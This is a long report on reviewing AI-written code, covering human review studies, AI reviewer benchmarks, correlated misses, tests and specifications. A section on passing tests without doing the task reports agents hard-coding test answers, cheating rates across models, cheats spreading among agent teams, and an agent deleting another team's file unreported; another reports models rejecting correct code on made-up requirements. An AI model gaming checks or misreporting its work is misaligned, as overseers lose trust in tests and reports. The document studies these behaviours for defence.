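Reviewers were missing serious faults long before agents wrote code. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a 2015 paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford of Microsoft, argued that reviews often miss the functional problems that should stop a change. Other studies of review comments are consistent with this. Mäntylä and Lassenius found that 77% of the issues reviewers raised concerned how easy the code was to maintain, and only 23% concerned what it did. Di Biase and colleagues found that about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, dealt with possible security flaws.

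Review comments can't show how many flaws the reviewers missed, so researchers have to plant flaws to measure this. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to do an ordinary code review of a roughly 140-line change to a program for managing employees' holidays. The researchers didn't mention security.

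In one version, the program pasted whatever the user typed into a database command:

```java
"SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'"
```

One version of the code contained SQL injection, a textbook flaw, and 65% of the reviewers who got that version found it. The other version used a number from the user without checking its range, so someone could gain an advantage by entering a negative number. Only 21% found that flaw. Both flaws occur because the program uses input without checking it, and they have much the same remedy. But SQL injection has a recognizable pattern, whereas nothing in the code looks wrong when a range check is missing.

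The researchers then warned everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Even so, 60 of the 146 never found it.

A second experiment, in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether mentioning security from the start helps. The researchers planted two flaws in one change and divided 150 people into groups. One group got no special instruction, and another was told that the researchers were interested in security problems. The table combines the two experiments.

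| Planted flaw | Ordinary review | With a security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| No check for a negative number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Outdated method of scrambling passwords (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Private data in an error message (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |

The right-hand column is not quite comparable between the two experiments. In 2021, it includes people who found the flaw only on a second reading, after the warning. In 2022, it describes a separate group that received the instruction before starting.

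The 2022 instruction had a large effect for a sentence or two of text. Many of the people who missed the flaws without it said afterwards that they had been thinking about something else, such as readability, or didn't know enough about security. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Other groups got a security checklist as well as the instruction, but they found no more flaws than those with the instruction alone, even when the checklist was short and contained only items relevant to the change they were reviewing.

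The missing ownership condition in the invoice feature is most like the missing check for a negative number, which two-thirds of reviewers failed to find even after a warning. The missing ownership condition may be harder to find, because the diff contained everything reviewers needed to notice the missing negative-number check.

If each reviewer has a 21% chance of finding a flaw, and they miss it independently, two reviewers find it only 38% of the time (1 − 0.79² = 0.38), and a 90% chance takes ten reviewers. At 46% each, the rate for the error message with a security instruction, four reviewers are enough for a 90% chance. Assuming independence is optimistic, since reviewers tend to overlook the same things for the same reasons.

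The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, rewarded with a $5 donation to charity. They made some effort, as about half of those in the 2021 experiment found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted. People who maintain a project might do better because they know its rules and have to live with the consequences, but they might well do worse when they have many more pull requests to review.

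### Reviewers who start from an AI's comments

Many teams now run an AI reviewer before a person looks at the change. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested how this affects the person's review. They planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. The developers did some reviews alone and started others from a review by GPT-4 or from one that listed every planted issue. The researchers had prepared the complete list but told the developers that an AI had written it.

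Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. They focused on the lines it had commented on, whereas people working alone looked at a much wider range of places. GPT-4's help increased the number of minor issues they reported, but not the number of serious ones. It did not save them time, even when they had the complete list, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

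The experiment used GPT-4, which is several generations old, and programs of at most about 530 lines. Most of the planted issues concerned maintainability. A better AI reviewer would point people to more of the serious faults, but its comments would still narrow their attention, which would matter whenever it missed something. If it comments on the invoice button but not the query, the person will probably spend their time on the button. A company that requires both an AI review and a human one may therefore get less than two independent checks. Reading the diff before the AI's comments might avoid this, though the experiment didn't include this approach.

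### Checking code that you asked for yourself

The person who requests code from an agent is usually the first to see it, and in a small team may be the only one. Early experiments suggested that such people were badly overconfident. In the best known, a 47-person study by Perry and colleagues, participants with an early OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code than those without it on four of five tasks, but rated their code as more secure.

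That model is long obsolete, and later experiments have had mixed results on whether AI help makes code less secure. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) lists one by Sandoval and colleagues that found only marginal differences, and one by Asare and colleagues in which an AI assistant improved security on the harder of two problems. People still seem to trust AI help too much. Serafini and colleagues rigged a version of ChatGPT to recommend an insecure way of scrambling passwords to 76 participants, and warnings didn't overcome their reliance on it.

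*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes a more recent test in which 44 professional developers each completed tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They knew that the researchers would assess security. Copilot helped them write working code, but none of them produced a fully secure solution, with or without it. Many didn't realize that their finished code was insecure.

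The AI is not to blame for all of this, since the same developers also failed without its help. But a company that counts the requester's own approval as the human check relies on someone who may not know what to look for and has already seen the feature work.

### Does a human approval mean anything?

Monperrus is right that an approval can give false comfort, but "no assurance" is too strong. In an ordinary review, people miss most flaws that don't fit a familiar pattern, and tests and scanners often miss them too. Still, reviewers did catch some of these flaws, and they caught far more after being given a simple instruction.

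He also thinks that agents have made human review worse, but there is little evidence for this. Reviewers were already missing the check for a negative number in 2021, when people wrote nearly all code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tests the claim indirectly at a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. If lenient reviewers were letting more faulty AI-written code through, the developers should have had to repair it soon afterwards.

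After merging a pull request labelled as AI-written, developers were 0.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, once the researchers allowed for how active the developers were. That difference could easily be chance. The unadjusted difference was 5.3 points, against a base rate of 45.5%, but developers were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they seem simply to have been busier. The data doesn't show whether a fix repaired the same code, and a vulnerability that nobody has noticed doesn't lead to a fix.

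A direct test would give maintainers real agent-written changes to their own project, some with known vulnerabilities, and count how many of those vulnerabilities they found on a normal working day. None of these experiments did that. The test would also need to include AI reviewers, because a company choosing between human and AI reviewers needs to know which faults each would miss.

Reading risky code can be worthwhile even if readers miss most of the faults. Suppose one change in 50 still contains a serious fault after the automatic checks, and reading a change costs $50. If readers find 21% of these faults, the company pays for about 240 readings, or $12,000, for each fault it stops. If they find 46%, it pays about $5,400. Either amount could be cheap for code that protects other people's invoices, and asking the reader to look for security problems adds almost nothing to the cost.

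## How well AI reviewers find faults, and whether they repeat the writer's mistakes

A company can usually afford an AI review of every change, even if it can't spare a programmer for half an hour each time. In a large recent test, the best AI reviewer found 72% of known bugs, up from 48% for the best model five months earlier. But AI reviewers tend to miss the same bugs as each other, so a second one finds fewer additional bugs than you would expect from its score alone.

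### From pull request to review comment

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI reviewer built by Atlassian, which makes software for development teams. When somebody opens a pull request, the tool copies the repository and collects the diff, the description of the change and the ticket it came from. It puts these into a prompt with Atlassian's review guidelines, and a model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time) writes possible comments, each tied to a line of code.

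Two filters then remove weak comments. A smaller model checks whether each comment fits the code it refers to. A classifier trained on more than 50,000 earlier comments then predicts whether developers will change the code in response, and the tool posts the comments that pass. This gets rid of remarks like "Needs improvement". But the classifier learns from what developers act on, which doesn't always show whether a comment is correct. If developers have usually ignored warnings about a rare kind of attack, the classifier may learn to filter out those warnings.

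Newer reviewers work more like coding agents and can open other files, search the repository and run commands before they comment. This could help with the invoice feature. The diff doesn't show that a neighbouring receipts page checks who owns each receipt, but a reviewer that opens that page's code can notice the difference.

Teams decide how much power an AI reviewer has. Some reviewers only comment, while others can hold up a merge or approve one without a person. Atlassian requires a person to give the final approval. Its tool skips certain files, including the lock files that record the exact version of each outside library, so a separate check is needed to catch dangerous libraries listed there.

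### Recall, precision and incomplete lists of faults

Suppose a change contains four real faults. A reviewer leaves ten comments, and three of them each identify a different fault. The reviewer's recall, the share of real faults that it reports, is 3/4, or 75%, which makes its miss rate 25%. Its precision, the share of its comments that are right, is 3/10, or 30%. Researchers often combine the two in a score called F1, which is high only when both are high:

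$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.30 \times 0.75}{0.30 + 0.75} \approx 0.43$$

A reviewer can raise its recall by flagging everything, but then people have to read all the comments. Precision is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real change. If a comment describes a real fault that the researchers didn't know about, it still counts as wrong.

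### Why early benchmarks gave low scores

On three benchmarks published between September 2025 and March 2026, even the best AI reviewers caught about a third of known problems. The benchmarks are c-CRAB, introduced in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) and *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025). They draw the known problems from different sources and use different criteria for whether a comment is right.

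| Benchmark | Known problems | A comment is right if | Best reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-CRAB | 234 comments by human reviewers | An agent that follows it writes code that passes a test based on the human comment | Claude Code: 32.1% of tests passed |
| CR-Bench | 174 bugs reported after the change was merged | Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges that it describes the bug | GPT-5.2: recall 32.8%, precision 5.1% |
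| SWR-Bench | Changes that human reviewers asked for in 500 pull requests, plus 500 pull requests that needed none | Gemini 2.5 Flash judges that it matches a requested change | GPT-5: recall 35.9%, precision 14.7% |

On c-CRAB, Devin passed 24.8% of the tests, PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. For 41.5% of the tests, at least one of the four tools passed. Human reviewers score 100% by definition because the tests come from their comments, and a tool can fail by proposing a different fix from the reviewer's. In one pull request, a database field could hold only 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a field type without that limit. Claude Code spotted the problem but suggested a higher limit, so the revised code failed the test. About four-fifths of the tests check the code's text for a particular change instead of running the code. Two of the researchers read 92 of the tools' comments and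 judged 84% of them useful.

Precision on CR-Bench is very low partly because the benchmark lists only one bug per pull request. The published rates imply that GPT-5.2 left about six comments on each, and with that many comments even a reviewer that found every listed bug would have a precision of around 16%. The judging model rated 66% of GPT-5.2's comments as useful, including those about problems the benchmark doesn't list.

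SWR-Bench counts as a false alarm every comment on a pull request that needed no changes. Zeng and colleagues examined 100 of one tool's false alarms about how the code behaves, and attributed 48 to the tool not understanding the surrounding code. For example, the tool warned that a value might have the wrong type, although the same change had set the type. Yet GPT-5 found 65% of the requested changes that affected what the software did. Its overall score was lower partly because of disagreement about optional improvements, on which human reviewers also differ.

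### What newer models find

A more recent study, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), tested AI reviewers on 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code change containing them was merged, and people had found the other half afterwards. Each AI reviewer could explore the project but didn't know whether the change contained a bug. It ranked its findings by severity, and a panel of three models judged whether any of the top five described the known bug.

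Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, which led the field five months earlier. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure is good evidence for Monperrus's claim that agents can find faults that people miss. It doesn't show that agents are better overall, because the researchers chose the bugs so that humans score 100% on one half and zero on the other. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has ever noticed, and a model can find the known bug even if its other four comments aren't worth reading.

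Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 more tasks from one large company's private code. The models had not seen this code in training, and confirming its bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project. In general, the reviewers did worse on large changes that mixed different kinds of work, and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code. They mostly read and searched, and even Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps. Text inside a change can also sway an AI reviewer, whether it is a misleading comment left by accident or an instruction planted by an attacker.

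AI reviewers differ widely in how many bugs they find. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, repeated their test in November with more models and three judges. The best systems still found only about a third of the bugs, though the strongest model tested was GPT-5.2, working mainly from the diff. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, yet the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A team that chose a reviewer by how sensible its comments looked could therefore end up with one that misses most bugs. Pereira and colleagues advise teams to test a reviewer on known bugs before relying on it, and to use it to help people rather than to decide what gets merged.

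### What developers do with the comments

Atlassian ran its AI reviewer for a year on more than 1,900 repositories, where it wrote over 54,000 comments. In one week of July 2025, developers changed the code in response to 38.7% of the AI's comments and 44.5% of human ones. Atlassian has since reported a rate of 40% to 45% for the AI, about the same as for human reviewers.

That is a respectable result for a reviewer built on a 2024 model. But it measures whether developers found the comments worth acting on, and the ones they acted on most were about readability, bugs and maintainability. The study doesn't count missed faults, so a reviewer could do equally well by pointing out untidy code, even if it never noticed a missing permission check. Some comments were also plainly wrong. One developer complained, "AI seems to think this is PHP code, it's Javascript".

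Pull requests with AI comments took a median of 14.4 hours to merge, compared with 20.7 hours for those without, and had 36% fewer human comments. Both measures also fell across the company after the tool became widely available, which makes it less likely that the differences arose because the AI commented on easier changes. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues interpret the fall in human comments as a lighter workload, but it could equally mean that people looked less carefully after the AI had reviewed the code. However, an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that they took longer to close with an AI reviewer.

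### Models that reject correct code

False alarms matter more when an AI reviewer can block a change. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models couldn't run tests.

When asked only for a yes or no, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 43 (26.2%) of the 164 correct solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of small Python problems. When it also had to explain each rejection and supply a fix, it rejected 120 (73.2%). The longer prompt led it to reject more of the faulty solutions too, but there was little room for improvement because it had accepted only four of them with the short prompt.

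The balance between correct and mistaken objections looks worse in ordinary work, where most changes are sound. If 10 changes in 100 are faulty, a reviewer with GPT-4o's rates would stop nearly all 10 under either prompt. It would also stop about 24 sound changes with the short prompt and about 66 with the long one. Developers who get that many mistaken objections will probably start to dismiss the correct ones too.

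Nearly half of the mistaken rejections, across all five models, claimed a logic error, often without an example to demonstrate it. Another 14% relied on a requirement the model had made up. The effect of the prompt varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejections on HumanEval rose only from 26% to 36%, and asking for an explanation without a fix slightly reduced Mistral's. These are older models judging very short functions, and a current agent that can run the code should do better. Jin and Chen propose running tests on both the original code and the model's proposed fix, to check its objections against evidence.

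A tendency to object may also partly explain the earlier finding that agents recognize about 70% of the flaws in their own code, since a model that objects to most code will recognize most flaws.

### Searching for vulnerabilities

Searching for a vulnerability is in some ways easier than reviewing a change. The kind of fault is known in advance, the model can search for hours, and it can prove that a fault is real by writing a working attack.

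In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

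When AI reports a possible flaw, the people who maintain the software still have to confirm that it exists, decide how serious it is, and check that the repair doesn't break something else. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. The count doesn't show how many of the rest were mistaken, trivial or waiting in a queue.

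AI can do part of the work of confirming reported bugs. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), agents searched 20 open-source projects for bugs of all kinds, and a panel of models then tried to demonstrate a sample of the reported bugs on real input. The panel confirmed about 85% of the sample. The researchers graded 180 of the findings by hand and agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a verdict.

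But maintainers hadn't chosen to fix most of these bugs. The best agent found 20.8% of the 2,457 bugs that maintainers repaired over the following 18 months, and at most 8.1% of any agent's findings were among those bugs. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the agents' valid findings unfixed for at least ten years. Some of those findings may be serious bugs that nobody has run into yet. Others are probably not worth fixing, and a model that can prove a bug exists can't determine from the code alone how much the bug matters to users.

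### How much a second AI reviewer adds

Many teams hope that a second AI reviewer will catch the faults the first one misses. The more the two miss the same faults, the less the second one helps.

Suppose that each reviewer misses 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they always miss the same faults, the second is useless and the pair misses 30%. For anything in between, the share that both miss is

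$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

where *m* is the miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The first term is what chance alone would give, and the second is the extra overlap.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

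With a correlation of 0.5, a team that assumed independence would let through more than twice as many faults as it expected.

The benchmarks suggest that AI reviewers miss many of the same problems. If the four tools in c-CRAB had missed problems independently, their individual scores imply that 69% of the tests would have been passed by at least one tool. The actual figure was 41.5%. The tools probably all failed the tests that depended on a project's own conventions, which none of them had information about.

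Repeating a review with the same model has a similar limit. A single review by Gemini 2.5 Flash found 13.9% of the requested changes in SWR-Bench. When Zeng and colleagues had the model write ten separate reviews and merge them into one, it found 30.4%. If each review's misses had been independent of the others', the ten would have found about 78% between them, although the merging step may have thrown out some correct comments. So a model misses some faults by chance and can find them on another attempt, but it misses the rest nearly every time. Five reviews by this small model, merged into one, cost less than half a cent per pull request.

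Newer agents show the same pattern. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, using several agents improved bug detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. Prompting a single agent to explore more improved detection by up to 5.8% and added only 10% to the cost.

A reviewer model from a different company may still repeat some of the writer's mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If this also holds for code review, models' errors could overlap more as the models improve, even as each one misses fewer faults.

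### Song's test of same-model and cross-model review

Song's own experiment, from October 2026, compares the two kinds of second reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, and five errors were planted in each, 150 in all. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed them under ten arrangements, in 900 sessions altogether.

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove that using two different models helped. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, since it found 64 errors in a single review, as many as Claude found in two. Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on the 29 pieces with complete data. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that could easily be chance.

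Working alone, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. These counts give an estimated correlation of about 0.3 between the models' misses, so the misses are well short of independent, but a second model can still help.

There are several reasons to be careful with these results:

- Song worked alone, and the records are incomplete. The files from Claude's reviews don't contain its raw output. Song excluded one set of them because most of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.
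- A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It compared keywords in Korean, although many of Claude's reviews were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings.
- Only ten of the 30 pieces were code. The others were tutorials and scripts for presentations. On code, Claude had the highest F1 score of any reviewer, 40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. The other models did better on the tutorials.

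More fundamentally, the errors were planted, so they can't show how often a reviewer overlooks the same things as the writer. A model asked to put a mistake into a program can identify it as one. The ownership condition is missing because the writer overlooked it, and a reviewer with the same training may overlook it too.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as reviewers of their own and each other's drafts on 116 programming tasks. Self-review had opposite effects on the two models. GPT-5.5 left mistakes in its drafts that it could catch on a second look. Claude seems to have caught most of what it could while writing, so its second look added little. Review can also introduce errors. In one case, a reviewer tidied a delicate boundary condition and broke a working program.

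Starting the review in a new session may help, since the reviewer doesn't see the reasoning that led to the mistake. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reported a clear benefit. But after the exclusions in the later study, the advantage over reviewing in the same session shrank to 1.5 points of F1, which could be due to chance. A second review in the same session did significantly worse than one in a new session.

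None of this helps with faults that every model makes. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, different models secured different tasks, but all six failed on more than half. A reviewer may still catch some of those faults, because it can examine the finished code and be told to look for security problems, but using another company's model doesn't guarantee that it will.

A person might be a more useful second reviewer than another agent, even if the person misses a larger share of bugs. The agents in Paina and colleagues' study reported much the same kinds of bug as each other, but a different mix from the ones that maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failure to handle a form of input that the program was supposed to accept made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the fixes.

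In the example above, a second AI reviewer whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's catches 35% of the faults the first one missed. A person who finds only 35% of all faults would catch as many, if their misses were independent of the AI's. In practice they won't be fully independent, particularly if the person reads the AI's comments first, and human review costs far more.

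## Whether tests, specifications and proofs can replace reading the code

A test fails whenever the program gives the wrong answer, so it can catch faults that a human or model reviewer misses because the code looks tidy. With good enough automatic checks, a team might not need to read its code changes.

Tests, specifications and proofs can each replace some of the reading of code, but they only check what somebody has written down. People then have to read the tests, the specification or the statement being proved. These are usually much shorter than the code, so reading them instead can save effort.

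### What a passing test shows

A passing test shows only that the program handled the tested inputs correctly, and it may still fail on others. Some tests generate inputs at random, which covers more cases but still misses rare faults. If a fault appears on one input in a million, 10,000 random inputs have about a 1% chance of revealing it. Attackers search for these rare inputs deliberately, so they are much more likely to find one.

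Code that passes its functional tests is often insecure, and a project's maintainers may reject it for other reasons too. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. They would have merged roughly a third to a half of the 265 changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

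Maintainers can be strict, and they don't always agree with one another. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. METR divides each model's score by 0.68, so a model whose changes they would merge for 34% of the problems gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still not merge roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

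Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed these faults. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Those problems don't directly harm users, and a linter can catch some of them.

The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human author can revise a change after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share that maintainers would reject may well be lower now. But test scores have risen too. According to Kadam, the best system passed 97% of SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, and OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark in February because its material had increasingly appeared in models' training data. With scores that high, the tests can hardly show which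 of two current models writes code that a maintainer would accept.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that the tests attached to an open-source change are sometimes too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 of the problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

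Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to be closer to the maintainer's standard. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades each change with hidden tests and with criteria that maintainers wrote about behaviour, style and the project's conventions. A change fails if it violates any criterion that would lead a maintainer to block it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* puts the work of preparing each task at 40 hours. So maintainers can apparently write down much of what they look for in a review, but few companies would spend a working week doing so for an ordinary change.

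### When the agent writes its own tests

In the invoice feature, the agent that forgot the ownership condition would probably also forget to test for it. Zietsman cites a 2025 study that found a similar pattern more generally. Errors in model-written checks were tightly clustered, while people's errors were widely scattered. The models' test suites focused on the kinds of mistake models make and missed many that people make.

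Mutation testing can find weak tests without anyone reading the program. A tool makes a small deliberate change to the code, such as deleting the ownership condition, and runs the tests again. If they still pass, no test checks that condition. This would protect the invoice feature against a later agent that removes the condition while tidying the code. It wouldn't have caught the original fault, because the tool can't delete a condition the agent never wrote.

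A person can also read the tests instead of the code and look for missing cases. If the tests have clear names, someone who knows the business can do this without being a strong programmer. But this only works if the program passes the tests by doing what it should.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Suppose a test creates invoice number 1001, for three items at 19.99 each, and expects a total of 59.97. An agent's first attempt ignores the quantity and returns 19.99. The agent then "repairs" it:

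```python
def invoice_total(invoice):
    if invoice.id == 1001:
        return Decimal("59.97")
    return sum(line.price for line in invoice.lines)
```

The test now passes, but any other customer who orders more than one of an item gets the wrong total. Anyone who read these four lines would see that they satisfy the test without calculating totals correctly.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, and notes that neither people nor AI judges detect it reliably. The benchmark plants known loopholes in its tasks so that software can record when an agent uses one.

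Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in an average of 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in an average of 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

The scenarios include shortcuts other than gaming tests, so these rates don't measure how often code games its tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The estimates are also rough. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large for chance to explain, so a team's choice of model affects how much it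 can trust a passing test.

The instructions also matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

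Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave single agents the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. Many companies would innocently tell an agent much the same thing, since it describes how their automatic checks work.

After one agent's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected. A team that relies on AI review to catch cheats should therefore also keep rejected ones out of what other agents read.

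Most of these results come from one small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna. Every problem also had a test that could be passed only by cheating, and such tests are rarer in ordinary work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

Evaluators keep finding similar behaviour outside such experiments. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solved test tasks with information they would not have had in real use. People checked each case NIST counted, but NIST warns that its search may have missed others.

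Other automatic measures of quality have the same weakness. In Kadam's review of 628 studies, optimizing a single score tended to produce code that suited the score. Some fixes satisfied the analysis tool but not human reviewers, and some models trained this way wrote trivial code. In Kadam's own tests, sending the agent the issues a tool had flagged reduced the number of issues, but an AI judge rated the resulting code lower for every model.

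One simple protection is to keep some tests where the agent can't read or change them. Another is to require a person to review any diff that edits an existing test. In the example above, a hidden test with a different invoice number would expose the cheat. Someone still has to write that test and decide what the right total is.

### When the description doesn't match the code

A person who doesn't read the diff will probably read its description, which the agent usually writes. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found a serious mismatch in 406, or 1.7%.

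They scored each pull request with a formula:

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

The first term measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The second measures whether the kinds of file it mentions changed, and the third whether its wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counts as a serious mismatch. A description that claims new tests when no test file changed might get 0 for files and full marks for the other two terms, which gives 0.6, just below the threshold.

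Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the method is crude. On 600 pull requests that they also judged by hand, about 74% of the mismatches it flagged were real, and it found about 55% of the real ones. Those rates would put the true share of mismatches nearer 2.4%, though the hand-checked sample wasn't a simple random one. The method is worse at detecting subtle mismatches. If the description of the invoice feature promised that customers could download "only their own invoices", the faulty version would still score well.

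Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. The most common fault, in 45.4%, was claiming a change that the code didn't contain. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, which is arguably worse for someone deciding whether to read the diff, because the omission makes a risky change look small. A further 18.8% were boilerplate or unfinished.

Reviewers seem to catch many of these mismatches. Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches, compared with 80.0% of the others, but GitHub Copilot accounts for much of that difference. It produced 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects merged only eight of those, probably in part because many were unfinished drafts. Projects merged 107 of the other four agents' 172 mismatched pull requests, or 62%. Most of these came from OpenAI's Codex.

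An error rate of around 2% may be tolerable when a summary helps a reader find their way through a diff, but less so when the summary is all that anybody reads. A team that merges 500 agent-written changes a month could expect roughly ten badly wrong descriptions, and could identify them only by looking at the code. Some checks are easy to automate, such as confirming that a change contains new tests when its description lists them.

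### What a specification adds

Many tests are a weak check because they come from the same source as the code. A specification is supposed to come instead from a person who knows what the company wants. Zietsman argues that without a specification, an AI reviewer can only compare the code with itself.

Zietsman tested this in three small experiments, each using five short Python functions with one planted bug apiece. AI reviewers read each function five times with no specification. Separately, a program ran "given, when, then" scenarios against the same functions. The scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments.

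The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as mishandling leap years or cutting a list off one item early. Claude found all of them every time. Zietsman had expected it to miss some, and concluded that the argument applies only to faults that general programming knowledge doesn't reveal.

The second used violations of trade conventions. Claude found three of the five in every review, including a flat tax rate where the tax should rise in bands. It found the fourth, a mistake in calculating a start-up's share options, in four reviews out of five. It never found the fifth, a function that estimated interest rates between two dates by drawing a straight line, where the bond market's convention uses logarithms. In all five reviews of that function, Claude questioned whether the data was in order and then declared the function correct.

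The third experiment added reviewers from OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel that an aircraft must keep in reserve | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| When the trading day for natural gas begins | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
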